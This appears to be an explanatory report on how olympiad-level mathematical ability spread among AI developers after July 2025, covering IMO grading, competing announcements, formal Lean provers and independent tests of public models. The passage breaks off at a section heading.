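# How olympiad-level mathematics spread among AI developers after July 2025

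## The contest, the first gold scores and how to measure a lag

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the main world mathematics contest for school students. It began in Romania in 1959 with seven countries and now draws teams from more than 110. AI developers use its problems to test how well their systems reason, and in July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported the first AI scores high enough for a gold medal. Others, including ByteDance and Harmonic, soon reported the same level, and more followed over the next year. Every entrant works on the same six problems and the gold cutoff is public, so the spread of this skill is easier to date than most. This makes the IMO a fairly clean case for studying how long a developer stays ahead once its system nears the top of the human range in a skill.

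### How the contest works

Each country sends up to six students, all under 20 and not yet at university. They have four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two consecutive days. Under the IMO's *Regulations* (2025), they may bring pens, rulers and compasses, but no books, calculators or computers. Each problem is worth a whole number of points from 0 to 7, so the maximum score is 42. The problems come from algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging). The IMO gives their planned order of difficulty, from easiest to hardest, as 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6, so each day ends with its hardest problem and Problem 6 should be the hardest overall.

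A correct answer without a proof earns few marks. In Problem 6 from 2025, for example, contestants had to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 by 2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. A full solution has to give an arrangement with that number of tiles and prove that no arrangement can use fewer.

Judging such arguments takes people and time. Evan Chen, an American olympiad coach who blogs as vEnhance, marked scripts at the 2024 and 2025 contests and describes the process in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025). Before the exam, graders called coordinators draw up a marking scheme for each problem that sets the marks for partial progress. They then read the scripts and meet the leaders of each national team, who have also read them, to agree on a mark. Chen likens the leaders to defence attorneys and the coordinators to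 prosecutors, though he says the meetings are friendlier than this comparison suggests.

About half the contestants win a medal, with gold, silver and bronze awarded roughly in the ratio 1:2:3, so about one student in twelve gets gold. The Jury, made up of the team leaders, decides the winners after the marking, so the gold cutoff moves with the difficulty of the paper. It ranged from 24 to 35 points in the ten contests from 2016 to 2025, according to the IMO's *Results*. It was 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025, when 72 of 630 contestants won gold (press reports at the time said 67). An AI system is at gold level if its score reaches that year's cutoff. No AI system can win a medal, so it always matters who graded its answers.

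### Two kinds of proof and the near miss of 2024

Contestants write natural-language proofs, which mix ordinary sentences with formulas, and a knowledgeable reader has to judge them. A formal proof is more like a computer program, written in a language such as Lean. A computer checks every step and accepts or rejects the whole proof.

The formal route appeals to AI developers mainly because the checking is automatic and never wrong. A few weeks before the 2025 contest, a participant in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) pointed out that a system can generate an enormous number of attempts and keep whichever one passes. But somebody must first translate the problem into the formal language.

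Natural language has the opposite problem. Large language models (LLMs), the text-trained programs behind chatbots, got much of their mathematical skill from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and a reward strengthens whatever worked. The reward is simple to set up when the answer is a number, but a proof of several pages has no answer key to match it against. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, an analysis from just before the contest, gave this as the reason LLMs were weak at proofs.

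In 2024 Google DeepMind took the formal route with two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which solved four of the six problems and scored 28, one point short of gold. Another point would have given them a gold score, but under conditions no student is allowed. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the computation took two to three days, according to Luong and Lockhart (2025) in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. In a blog post of the same title, the programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's 2024 account that the systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others.

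General-purpose LLMs were further behind. By Epoch AI's count before the IMO, the best of them had solved two of the six problems on the 2025 USAMO, a US national contest in the same format.

### Two announcements, two days apart

OpenAI announced its result first. On 19 July 2025, its researcher Alexander Wei said on X that an experimental model had scored 35 of 42 points. The discussion thread *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces his statement. The model read the official problem statements, worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in natural language. Three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently, then agreed unanimously on the marks. The model solved Problems 1 to 5 and offered no solution to Problem 6.

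Google DeepMind announced its result on Monday, 21 July. An advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini model that spends longer on hard problems, had solved the same five problems and also scored 35 points. It too worked in natural language and within the time limit. This time IMO coordinators graded the solutions, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score in Google's announcement.

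The order of the two announcements caused a quarrel, and the details affect what readers can infer from the dates. That year, the IMO coordinated officially with AI developers for the first time. According to The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025), which draws on Reuters, the judges certified the results of the companies that took part and asked them to publish on 28 July. OpenAI was not among them. Its researcher Noam Brown, quoted by Willison, said the IMO had invited the company about two months earlier to a version of the contest in Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on natural language, and Brown said nobody offered it a natural-language option. He also said that a board member had asked the company to wait until after the award ceremony, which it did, and that nobody asked it to wait longer.

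A volunteer who helped set and mark the problems complains in *IMO 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's announcement came within an hour of the students receiving their medals, and that rival companies then rushed to publish. One participant in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* relayed a coordinator's view that the Jury and coordinators found the timing "rude and inappropriate". Google's Demis Hassabis said pointedly that his company had held back at the board's request. Cai, Tong and colleagues report in *Google Gemini, OpenAI Gold Medal in Math Olympiad, Advancing AI* that Dolinar told Reuters the competition had allowed cooperating companies to publish on the Monday, so Google did not have to wait until the 28th.

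The second argument was over whose grading counts. Thang Luong, who led Google's effort, maintains in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI and Google outdo the mathletes but not each other* (2025), a reprint from TechCrunch, that nobody can claim a gold-level result without using the IMO's own marking guideline. The volunteer marker who wrote *IMO 2025* calls any AI developer's claim of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a few individual graders is very different from going through the full process. Another marker, in *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to evaluate scripts on the spot. Real coordination uses confidential marking schemes, input from team leaders and discussion among colleagues. Neither marker says which companies did this. Dolinar publicly confirmed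 Google's score, and his confirmation and the markers' accounts could both be true if companies had their scripts graded in different ways.

The choice of grader probably made little difference to the scores. A complete proof earns 7 under any sensible scheme, and the details of the scheme matter mainly for partial credit. Both companies had five complete proofs and nothing on the sixth problem that earned a mark, so graders had little to disagree about. But losing one mark to a small gap would have turned 35 into 34, and gold into silver. Chen says the scheme for Problem 3 was so strict that he had to call over a senior colleague several times to confirm it to team leaders. OpenAI's three medallists presumably graded without the confidential schemes, so its 35 is slightly less certain than Google's. The risk of an error looks small, because both companies published their proofs for anyone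 to check, and Epoch AI, though otherwise unimpressed by the result, found no logical gaps in the five solutions in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025).

### What the companies disclosed

The scores are solid. The conditions behind them are much murkier.

Google explained its method in more detail than OpenAI did. Its model used what Luong and Lockhart call parallel thinking, exploring several possible solutions at once and combining them before giving a final answer. The company had trained it with new reinforcement-learning techniques on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data. It also gave the model a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and general hints on how to approach IMO problems. OpenAI described its approach only in outline, as general-purpose reinforcement learning plus more test-time compute (computation spent solving a problem rather than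 training the model). Its researcher Jerry Tworek said the model had received "very little IMO-specific work", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that three people started the project a few months before the contest. They could build on everything else OpenAI had made, but a well-equipped rival could repeat a project of that size quickly.

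Neither company disclosed in its announcement how much computation its model used or how many attempts it made per problem, and a participant in *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* noted that the companies had not posted their prompts. The IMO reviewed the answers, but Dolinar said it "cannot validate the methods", according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*.

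The missing numbers matter because the time limit constrains a machine much less than a student. A thousand copies of a model running in parallel for four and a half hours do 4,500 hours of work. The same Scientific American article objects that developers often have a model write many solutions and then pick its own best one, which is like letting several students work separately and hand in only the strongest script. This is a serious objection to comparing models with human contestants. The amount of computation also matters for the spread of the capability, because a company can announce a result that needs a vast amount of it long before it can sell that capability.

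### Why so many scores landed on exactly 35

Two companies with different methods got the same score by solving the same five problems. This match is mostly due to the exam, rather than to coincidence or to the two systems being equally good.

Epoch AI analysed the 2025 contest using Chen's difficulty ratings for olympiad problems, on which he calls a 50 "brutal". The first five problems scored 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and the sixth scored 50. A typical paper has two easy problems, two medium ones and two hard ones, but this one had a single hard problem. Since 2000, only one other paper has had five problems rated 25 or lower. Problem 3 is normally among the hardest, and Chen usually counts himself lucky to solve a problem in that position within the four and a half hours. This time he had a full written solution within an hour of waking, and he concluded that the cutoffs would be high.

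Only 6 of the 630 contestants got full marks on Problem 6, 55 got partial marks and the other 569 scored zero, according to Willison's figures. No AI system found the right number of tiles, let alone a proof.

A strong contestant in 2025 tended to solve five problems but not the sixth. Chen counted 45 students tied on 35 points. The IMO's current tables imply 46, since *Team Score Distribution* places a 35 at joint 27th and there were 72 golds. Either way, well over half of the gold medallists had exactly the minimum score for gold. The AI systems also scored 35, because they too solved every problem except the sixth.

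The many students tied on 35 also determined the gold cutoff. A strict one-in-twelve share of the 630 contestants would have been about 52 golds, but 26 students had scored above 35, so the Jury could award only 26 golds or 72. It chose 72. If it had set the cutoff one point higher, five perfect solutions would have earned silver, and neither company would have had a gold score to report. *IMO medal boundaries*, a study of how the Jury sets its cutoffs, mentions a 2015 suggestion to rank students with equal totals by the sum of the squares of their marks. This would have helped little in 2025, because everyone with five sevens and a zero would still have been tied.

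A score of 35 shows that an AI system could reliably solve problems rated up to 25 and could not solve one rated 50. It does not show how the system would do on problems rated in between, so a system that could manage problems rated 30 and another that could manage problems rated 45 would both have scored 35. Epoch AI argues that the result was not even clear evidence of a new ability, since an earlier version of Deep Think had already solved a USAMO problem rated 30 by May 2025. In 2024, AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40, harder than any an AI system solved at the 2025 contest. Epoch AI does see an improvement in reliability, because the models got all five problems right with one submission per problem. That is a large gain for LLMs, given that the models available to the public that month fell well short of gold, but it gives no way to rank the developers who reached 35.

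### Lags and leads

How fast others caught up depends on what counts as catching up, and there are at least three ways to define it. All three measure the lag from the first report of the capability by anyone.

The announcement lag is the time until another developer reports reaching the same level. The access lag is the time until outsiders can use a system of that level. The open-weight lag is the time until an open-weight model reaches that level. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. An invented example with three developers called Alder, Birch and Cedar shows how much the three lags can differ.

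| Date (invented) | Event | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Alder reports a gold-level score | Start of the count |
| 15 March | Birch reports a gold-level score | Announcement lag: 14 days |
| 1 June | Alder opens its gold-level system to paying customers | Access lag: 92 days |
| 1 December | Cedar publishes the weights of a gold-level model | Open-weight lag: 275 days |

The two-week lag matters to someone worried about a rival company catching up. A mathematician who wants to use such a system has to wait three months. The nine-month lag matters to anyone concerned with what people can do with a model that no company can switch off or monitor.

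For the real contest, the count starts on 19 July 2025. The first announcement lag, from OpenAI to Google DeepMind, is two days. It was unclear that week when the access lag would end. OpenAI said it did not plan to release anything with this level of mathematical ability for several months, and Tworek thought the end of the year was possible. Google promised its model to a group of trusted testers, including mathematicians, and then to subscribers of its most expensive plan. Luong said in Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) that the promised model was very close to the Gemini model already on offer. An access date should include who gets access, since releasing a model to a few dozen chosen testers is very different from releasing it to the general public.

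The main advantage of announcement dates is that they are easy to find, but they can be badly misleading about who was ahead. Suppose Birch's system had in fact reached gold level on 20 February and the company then spent three weeks on outside grading, while Alder's system reached it on 27 February and Alder published almost at once. Birch was a week ahead, but the announcements put Alder two weeks ahead. Something like this may have happened in July 2025, when Google waited for the coordinators and for permission and OpenAI did not. If the IMO had made Google wait until 28 July, the lag would have been nine days instead of two, even though the systems were the same.

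The contest calendar also distorts the dates. New IMO problems appear only once a year, so a developer whose system was good enough in April had no new IMO paper to prove it on until July, and reports cluster just after the contest. Reports that come months later are weaker evidence, because by then the solutions are widely available online and may be in the model's training data. Some results may also never be reported, since a company can keep both failures and successes private. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* notes that a student who scores zero on a problem, by contrast, still has the mark published.

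Then there is the lead itself, which can mean two things. A lead in time is how long the follower needs to reach the point where the leader stands now. A lead in capability is how much better the leader's system is on a given day. The two are connected by the follower's rate of progress:

lead in time = lead in capability ÷ the follower's rate of improvement

Say that someone gives Alder's and Birch's systems 100 problems harder than the olympiad's, and they solve 60 and 45. Alder's lead in capability is 15 problems. If Birch gains 5 problems a month, it will reach Alder's present level in three months. If it gains 15 a month, it needs only one. The gap in ability is the same in both cases, but the lead in time is three times shorter when Birch moves faster. (Alder will have moved on in the meantime, so Birch may be no closer to drawing level.)

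A short lag is therefore compatible with a large gap in ability, as long as the followers are improving quickly. The 2025 olympiad helped date when systems reached a certain level of skill, subject to the distortions above, but it could not show how far apart they were at the time because nearly all the strong systems scored 35.

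## Machine-checked proofs from ByteDance, Harmonic and Axiom

If a computer can check every step of a proof, it matters much less who the graders were. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and Harmonic, a Californian start-up, both attempted the 2025 IMO problems in Lean, as Google DeepMind had done with AlphaProof for the 2024 problems. ByteDance announced its result on 23 July, four days after OpenAI, and Harmonic followed on 28 July. In December another start-up, Axiom, and a newer ByteDance system attempted the Putnam, a contest for university students.

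### What a Lean check settles

A Lean file contains the statement of a theorem and a proof of it, which has to build on a few basic axioms and on Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that volunteers have written in Lean. A proof with a gap fails Lean's check, so nobody has to decide whether the gap is serious enough to deduct a mark. Anyone who doubts the result can download the file and run the check again. This makes a checked proof better evidence that a system can solve a problem than the judgment of a panel of three medallists.

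But Lean checks only the statement it receives, and a small slip in translating a problem from English can change its meaning. In *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), Jiangjie Chen, Wenxiang Chen and colleagues at ByteDance note, for example, that Lean defines 1 divided by 0 as 0, and 2 minus 3 as 0 when both are natural numbers. A translation that overlooks such a case may be false, or far easier to prove than the original. At least 15 statements in PutnamBench, a widely used collection of more than 600 past Putnam problems in Lean, did not match the English, according to *Aleph prover*, Logical Intelligence's account of its own system. PutnamBench has since adopted corrections for all 15.

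Many olympiad problems also require contestants to find an answer, such as the largest possible value of a constant. A Lean theorem has to include that answer, so it must be supplied before the proving starts.

A shared set of Lean translations would have removed some of the doubt. Joseph Myers, an IMO coordinator who also writes Lean proofs of olympiad problems, believes that the IMO was ready to supply Lean versions but that the AI developers wanted the problems only in English (Meiburg's thread *Harmonic*, 2025, in the Lean community's chat archive). ByteDance and Harmonic then each wrote their own translations.

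A Lean file does not show how long the search for the proof took or how many machines it ran on.

### How Seed-Prover builds a proof

*Seed-Prover* (2025), by Luoxin Chen, Jinming Gu and colleagues, describes ByteDance's system of the same name. The system combines a language model trained in Lean with a set of procedures for using it.

Seed-Prover builds its proofs from lemmas, small results that help to prove a larger one. It has to write these first, whereas many earlier provers wrote the whole proof of a theorem in one go. In the developers' toy example, it proves 1 + 2 = 3 by proving 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + (1 + 1) = 3 and then combining them. Lean checks each lemma separately, so the system can store any lemmas proved in a failed attempt for use in later ones.

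During training, the model received a reward of 1 when Lean accepted its proof and 0 when it didn't. The developers left out problems the model already solved more than a quarter of the time. They also added hints, failed attempts and Lean's error messages to the prompts so that the model learned to use them.

How much test-time compute a problem gets depends on how hard it is. There are three levels:

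- In the light setting, the model makes 8 to 16 attempts and revises each one up to 8 to 16 times, using Lean's error messages and its own summary of what went wrong. This takes an hour or two. It was enough for Problem 2 of the 2022 IMO, which the model could otherwise prove only with a budget of 8,192 separate attempts.
- The medium setting helps when the main proof depends on a lemma that the model can't prove. That lemma gets a light run of its own, and any success feeds back into the main attempt. Proofs can exceed 1,000 lines and take hours or days.
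- The heavy setting explores the problem before trying to finish it. The model proposes properties that might hold, 10 to 50 at a time, until it has about 5,000 conjectures. (For a problem about an unknown function, it might guess that the function is periodic.) It then tries to prove or disprove each of them in the light setting.

In the heavy setting, every conjecture the system proves joins a pool of lemmas and can prompt further conjectures. After some days the pool holds several thousand facts. The system discards the irrelevant and trivial ones and ranks the rest, favouring lemmas it rarely managed to prove, since these often turned out to be crucial. It then uses a few hundred of the best in a final attempt in the medium setting.

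This uses a lot of computation. A light run allows at least 64 drafts per conjecture, so 5,000 conjectures could take 320,000 drafts before the final attempt begins.

Lean had too little support for geometry, so ByteDance built a separate program, Seed-Geometry, which applies known rules to a diagram until they yield no new facts. If the program still has not proved the desired fact, a language model suggests an extra point or line and the program tries again. The developers trained that model on problems from a computer-generated collection of 230 million.

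### What ByteDance had solved by the deadline

ByteDance took part by invitation, and the IMO required all submissions by 18 July. People translated the problems into Lean. For questions that asked for an answer, another ByteDance language model first suggested possible answers. The table combines the 23 July account from ByteDance Seed (2025), the company's AI research team, with the settings given in *Seed-Prover*.

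| Problem | Official mark | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1, combinatorics | 2 | Correct construction by the deadline; full proof of 4,000 lines after four more days |
| 2, geometry | 7 | Seed-Geometry proved it in two seconds |
| 3, number theory | 7 | Three days in the heavy setting; 2,000 lines |
| 4, number theory | 7 | Three days in the heavy setting; 4,000 lines |
| 5, combinatorics and algebra | 7 | One day in the medium setting |
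| 6, combinatorics | 0 | Not solved |
| Total | 30 | Silver level |

ByteDance had four complete proofs at the deadline and an official score of 30, which was below gold level. It says it confirmed the score with the IMO before publishing. It completed a fifth proof after the deadline, which would have raised the total to 35, but the IMO did not award those marks.

The abstract of *Seed-Prover* says that ByteDance's systems took part in the IMO and fully proved five of the six problems, and Harmonic's paper credits ByteDance with a gold-medal score. Both claims are true only if proofs finished after the deadline are counted. Only the 2 marks for Problem 1 depended on human judgement, since Lean gives no partial credit. That judgement could not have changed the medal, because even 6 marks for the problem would have left ByteDance on 34.

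ByteDance reported five complete proofs on 23 July, so its announcement lagged OpenAI's by four days. That gap makes ByteDance look closer to OpenAI than it was, because OpenAI's model had kept to the students' time limit, while ByteDance's Seed-Prover spent about a week on Problem 1.

Evan Chen rated Problem 1 the easiest on the paper. Combinatorics often relies on facts that are obvious from a picture but tedious to write out in Lean. On older IMO problems, Seed-Prover proved 72 of 85 in algebra but only 7 of 14 in combinatorics. How hard a problem is for students is therefore a poor guide to how long a formal prover will need.

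### How Aristotle searches

Harmonic's system, Aristotle, builds a proof one step at a time. Tudor Achim, Alex Best and colleagues describe it in *Aristotle* (2025).

The search starts from a goal, which is a statement still to be proved. The model suggests next steps in Lean, such as splitting the goal into cases, and Lean returns the new goals that each step creates. The same model estimates how promising each state of the proof is. The game-playing program AlphaZero chooses chess moves in a similar way.

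A proof step might split a claim about whole numbers into an even case and an odd case. For the step to work, Aristotle must prove both cases, but it needs only one successful approach for each. It therefore chooses the most promising step and then works on the hardest goal that step creates, because proving the easy case is wasted effort if the hard one fails. It can also try to disprove a goal, which exposes false goals early. When two routes lead to essentially the same position, the program merges them, so the possibilities form a graph instead of a tree.

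The harder olympiad problems require more than search. A second part of the system writes a proof in ordinary language and breaks it into lemmas with very short proofs. It then translates the lemmas into Lean and uses Lean's error messages to correct the translations. The search tries to prove each lemma. If the main theorem is still unproved, the system marks which lemmas it has proved and writes a new list of lemmas.

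The ordinary-language proof doesn't have to be right. Aristotle's draft for Problem 4 treated a sequence that decreases at one point as one that keeps decreasing, an error that a human grader might have missed or taken marks off for. Aristotle kept the main idea and fixed the error while turning the argument into Lean.

Harmonic also retrained the model during the attempt. After a round of failures on a problem, it trained the model on that round's search records and tried again, so the model that finally solved a hard problem had already been trained on failed attempts at it. Before the contest, this retraining had let Aristotle solve difficult problems that the original model could not solve with the same search budget.

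A separate program, Yuclid, again handled geometry, and Harmonic has published it for anyone to use. People translated the six problem statements, and a language model with programming tools proposed the answers. Aristotle proved Problems 1 to 5 and failed on Problem 6. The model had more than 200 billion parameters, and Harmonic ran many copies of the lemma process in parallel. *Aristotle* gives no running time.

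### How solid are Harmonic's five proofs?

Harmonic's *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad* claims that the company's proofs did not need human checking because Lean had verified them. Lean users found that this claim was slightly too strong.

The proofs of Problems 3 and 4 use a command called native_decide, which runs a calculation as ordinary compiled code and accepts the result. Relying on these proofs means trusting Lean's compiler as well as its small core, and Lean users know of ways to exploit this. In Meiburg's thread, Myers argues that such a proof needs manual review and so counts as an informal solution. He says the same of geometry proofs that rely on information read off a diagram. By that standard, only Harmonic's proofs of Problems 1 and 5 are fully formal.

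The five solutions very probably deserve 35 points, although no IMO grader marked them. Kim Morrison, another participant, checked the uses of native_decide and thought they looked correct. Achim, Harmonic's chief executive, replied that the company could disable the command with little loss of performance.

Myers also asked whether Aristotle had received the answers along with the problems. Achim confirmed that a separate system had proposed the answers and passed them on without any reasoning, but he would not say more about how that system worked. Finding the answer can be a large part of an olympiad problem, so the published proofs cover only part of what Harmonic's systems did.

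Harmonic published on 28 July, nine days after OpenAI. The IMO had asked cooperating companies to wait until that day, and Myers thanked Harmonic for waiting. The delay probably reflects the IMO's request more than any lag behind other developers.

Limited public access began on the same day. Harmonic opened a waiting list for a test version of an iPhone app and said in a press release that the rollout was starting at once. The Decoder reported that an interface for programmers was still in the works. By September people could register for early access on the company's website. None of this shows that ordinary users had the olympiad system, which had needed a very large model, many parallel runs and retraining on each problem. ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover 1.5* (2025), a post from 24 December, still described outside access as a plan.

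### Copying or a common cause?

| | Seed-Prover | Aristotle |
|---|---|---|
| Way of writing a proof | Whole drafts, then revisions | One step at a time, in a search |
| Source of lemmas | The model's own drafts and a pool of conjectures | An ordinary-language proof cut into pieces |
| Gains from failed attempts | Proved lemmas and summaries | Proved lemmas and a retrained model |
| Geometry | Separate program | Separate program |
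| Translation of the problems | By people | By people |
| IMO 2025 | Four proofs by the deadline, a fifth later | Five proofs, date of completion not published |

In *Aristotle*, Achim and colleagues call the resemblance "convergent evolution" and find it noteworthy that two such different methods reached gold level at the same time. A sceptic might instead suspect that one company copied the other.

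The dates make that very unlikely. ByteDance first described Seed-Prover's olympiad run on 23 July, and Harmonic presented its finished proofs five days later, which is too little time to design and train a system with 200 billion parameters. ByteDance had its five proofs before Harmonic had shown anything.

The two companies borrowed heavily from the same earlier work, though. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, a 2023 paper by Albert Jiang and colleagues, had proposed writing an informal proof, turning it into a formal outline with gaps and having a prover fill them. Harmonic presents its lemma process as a version of this idea, and ByteDance discusses it as the closest alternative to its conjecture pool. Both companies' geometry programs follow AlphaGeometry's approach. AlphaProof had shown in 2024 that reinforcement learning, with Lean checking the proofs, could solve olympiad problems. Lean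 and Mathlib were free, and so were several large sets of training problems.

The unusual parts of ByteDance's and Harmonic's systems differ, which suggests that neither company copied the other. ByteDance had the enormous pool of conjectures, while Harmonic had the step-by-step search and the retraining. Most of what the systems share was publicly available before 2025.

Some of this knowledge also moved with people. *Seed-Prover* lists Huajian Xin, Huaiyuan Ying and Chi Zhang as contributors. It also cites papers whose lead authors have the same names: one on a prover from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, one on a public collection of Lean problems and one on the geometry program that ByteDance rebuilt as Seed-Geometry.

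Both companies drew on the same ideas, but they probably succeeded in July 2025 and not a year earlier because general language models had become much better at mathematical reasoning. Both systems start from such a model, and Harmonic's depends on one for its informal proofs. The annual contest then gave everyone the same date to report results. The companies' totals matched, as OpenAI's and Google's did, because the sixth problem was much harder than the first five.

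That points to a common cause and to a good deal of shared earlier work. It also suggests that a developer gains little time by keeping its design secret if its rivals have read the same papers and can build on similar language models.

Direct influence between the rivals became more plausible later. By December the ByteDance team was citing *Aristotle*, and its new system had become somewhat more like Harmonic's. Seed-Prover 1.5 uses one model to write a proof in ordinary language, a second to turn it into a Lean outline made of lemmas, and a third to prove the lemmas. The system breaks down any lemma that is too hard and revises the outline if a lemma turns out to be false. ByteDance said it made the change because language models had become much better at writing rigorous proofs in ordinary language. That improvement would have pushed ByteDance in this direction even without Harmonic's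 example.

### The Putnam in December 2025

The Putnam is a contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. It has twelve problems, worth ten points each, split across two three-hour sessions. The 2025 exam, held on 6 December, allowed formal provers to be tested on new problems, which avoided the doubts that come with using an old exam.

Axiom entered its system AxiomProver in the 2025 Putnam. The company says in *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) that an official proctor sent it each session's problems after the session had begun. AxiomProver had solved eight of the twelve problems by the end of the exam and solved the other four over the following days. Anyone can recompile the twelve proofs from *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, Axiom's public collection of the solutions, but the timing is known only from Axiom's account.

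Some descriptions overstate the result. ZenML's *Formal Verification and Verified AI for Mathematical Reasoning at Scale* (2025), a software vendor's summary, gives AxiomProver 120 points out of 120, compared with 110 for the best student and 103 for the best AI system working in ordinary language. But the student had six hours, and in that time AxiomProver completed eight solutions, worth 80 points.

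Axiom Math's published running times are hard to interpret. It lists 354 minutes for Problem B5 and 270 for B1, but both problems come from the second session, which lasts only 180 minutes, and both were supposedly solved before the exam ended. The figures may add together work that ran in parallel, so they don't show how long anyone waited for a proof. The twelve solutions took about 105 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) and came to nearly 12,000 lines of Lean.

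Axiom has explained less about its method than ByteDance or Harmonic. When it released the proofs in January 2026, it said that a technical report would follow. The collection describes AxiomProver as an ensemble of several agents, and ZenML mentions reinforcement learning on Lean data and repeatedly breaking goals into smaller ones, which would make it similar to the other two. Unlike them, it has no geometry program. Problem B1 involved circles through coloured points, and AxiomProver proved it directly in Lean, which surprised its developers. By May 2026 it could also take a problem in plain English and write the Lean statement, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). A person no longer has to translate the problem, but someone still has to check that the Lean statement matches it.

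In *Seed Prover 1.5 proves 11 / 12 Putnam 2025 in 9 hours*, Zheng (2025) announced ByteDance's result to the Lean community on 19 December, thirteen days after the exam. Seed Prover did not prove A5, the problem for which AxiomProver had needed its longest proof, at 2,054 lines. ByteDance allowed each problem the equivalent of up to 40 days on one H20, an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Using that much in nine hours would require more than 100 chips working on a single problem at once.

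The two systems were slow on different problems, which probably would not have happened if they shared the same design. Seed-Prover 1.5 proved B4 in two hours and B6 in three, while AxiomProver solved both only after the exam. B2 took Seed-Prover 1.5 six hours but was one of AxiomProver's quicker successes.

ByteDance also ran its new system on the 2025 IMO problems. It proved Problem 3 in 5 hours and Problem 4 in 8, where the old system had needed three days for each, and Problem 1 in 16.5 hours instead of a week. *Seed-Prover 1.5* rules out any leak of these problems into the training data, though by then the developers knew the problems well and could have tuned their methods to them. Only Problems 2 and 5 took less than the four and a half hours that a student gets for three problems. The formal approach was therefore still slower than the natural-language models from OpenAI and Google,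 which had solved all five problems within the time limit five months earlier, in July.

The compute needed to produce these proofs fell quickly. In July, Seed-Prover solved about half of PutnamBench in its medium setting, which used 18 chip-days per problem. In December, the new Lean prover, running without the outlines, solved slightly more with about 0.4 chip-days per problem, roughly 45 times less. The full system solved 88% with 10 chip-days. ByteDance published the method along with the scores, which makes the next developer's job easier.

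None of these teams was especially large. *Seed-Prover* lists 36 contributors and its successor lists 22, though both teams could use ByteDance's models and chips. Harmonic's paper lists 23, and the company had raised $175 million by July 2025. Axiom names 21 people. It was founded in March 2025 and raised $64 million that year, according to the news item *Axiom Math's AI system solves unsolved problems and advances automated proofs*, the only source for those figures.

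Axiom went from its founding to twelve machine-checked Putnam proofs in about nine months. Members of its team had already been involved in related work. They include Evan Chen, whose difficulty ratings ByteDance had used to describe its results; Jimmy Xin, one of the creators of PutnamBench; and Jujian Zhang, whom Harmonic had thanked in its paper on Aristotle. One of the two people who led work on the prover, who goes by GasStationManager, had discussed in the Lean chat in July whether Harmonic's use of native_decide was safe.

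## Independent tests of publicly available models

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, ByteDance and Harmonic each reported on a system of their own, and in July 2025 most outsiders could not use any of them. Two groups of academics meanwhile tested models that anyone could pay for on the same six problems. One group found that the best public models fell short of a bronze medal. The other built a scaffold, a program that makes a model draft, check and revise its work over many calls, and used it to get five complete proofs from one of those same models within days of the contest. The access lag was therefore days with a scaffold and months without one.

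### Thirty-two attempts per answer

MathArena, a platform run from ETH Zurich and the INSAIT institute in Sofia, tests models on contest problems as soon as they are released, before they can end up in training data. The paper *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes how the platform tested models on the 2025 IMO. For each answer, a model wrote 32 proofs and judged them in pairs in a knockout tournament, and only the winner went to the graders. The team did this four times for each of the six problems, so each model's score is based on 24 proofs chosen from 768.

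The graders wrote their own marking scheme, with points for partial progress. Two of them marked each proof independently, without knowing which model had written it. The table gives the average marks.

| Model | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 2.3 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 16.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 1.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 13.3 |
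| o3 (OpenAI) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 2.9 |

A bronze medal required 19 points and a gold medal 35. In the week of the contest, the best score by a publicly available model was Gemini's 13.3 points, or 31.6% of the maximum. According to Scientific American, none of the five models tested at first produced a completely correct solution. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August, later scored 38.1%, and its 24 answers cost about $200.

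Even these scores overstate the models' ability. After looking through some of the raw proofs, one judge estimated that the scores would have dropped below 10% without the tournament. The judge also noticed that some rejected proofs read better than the winners but contained more factual errors, so the models seem to have chosen partly on correctness. Grok 4 often gave an answer with no explanation, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes cited theorems that don't exist.

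Still, a model that can pick a decent proof out of 32 mostly bad ones must have some ability to tell good mathematics from bad. In the spring, Epoch AI had made the related point that available models seemed to have much of what they needed to solve the USAMO problems they were failing, and that minor improvements might be enough.

### A loop of solving and checking

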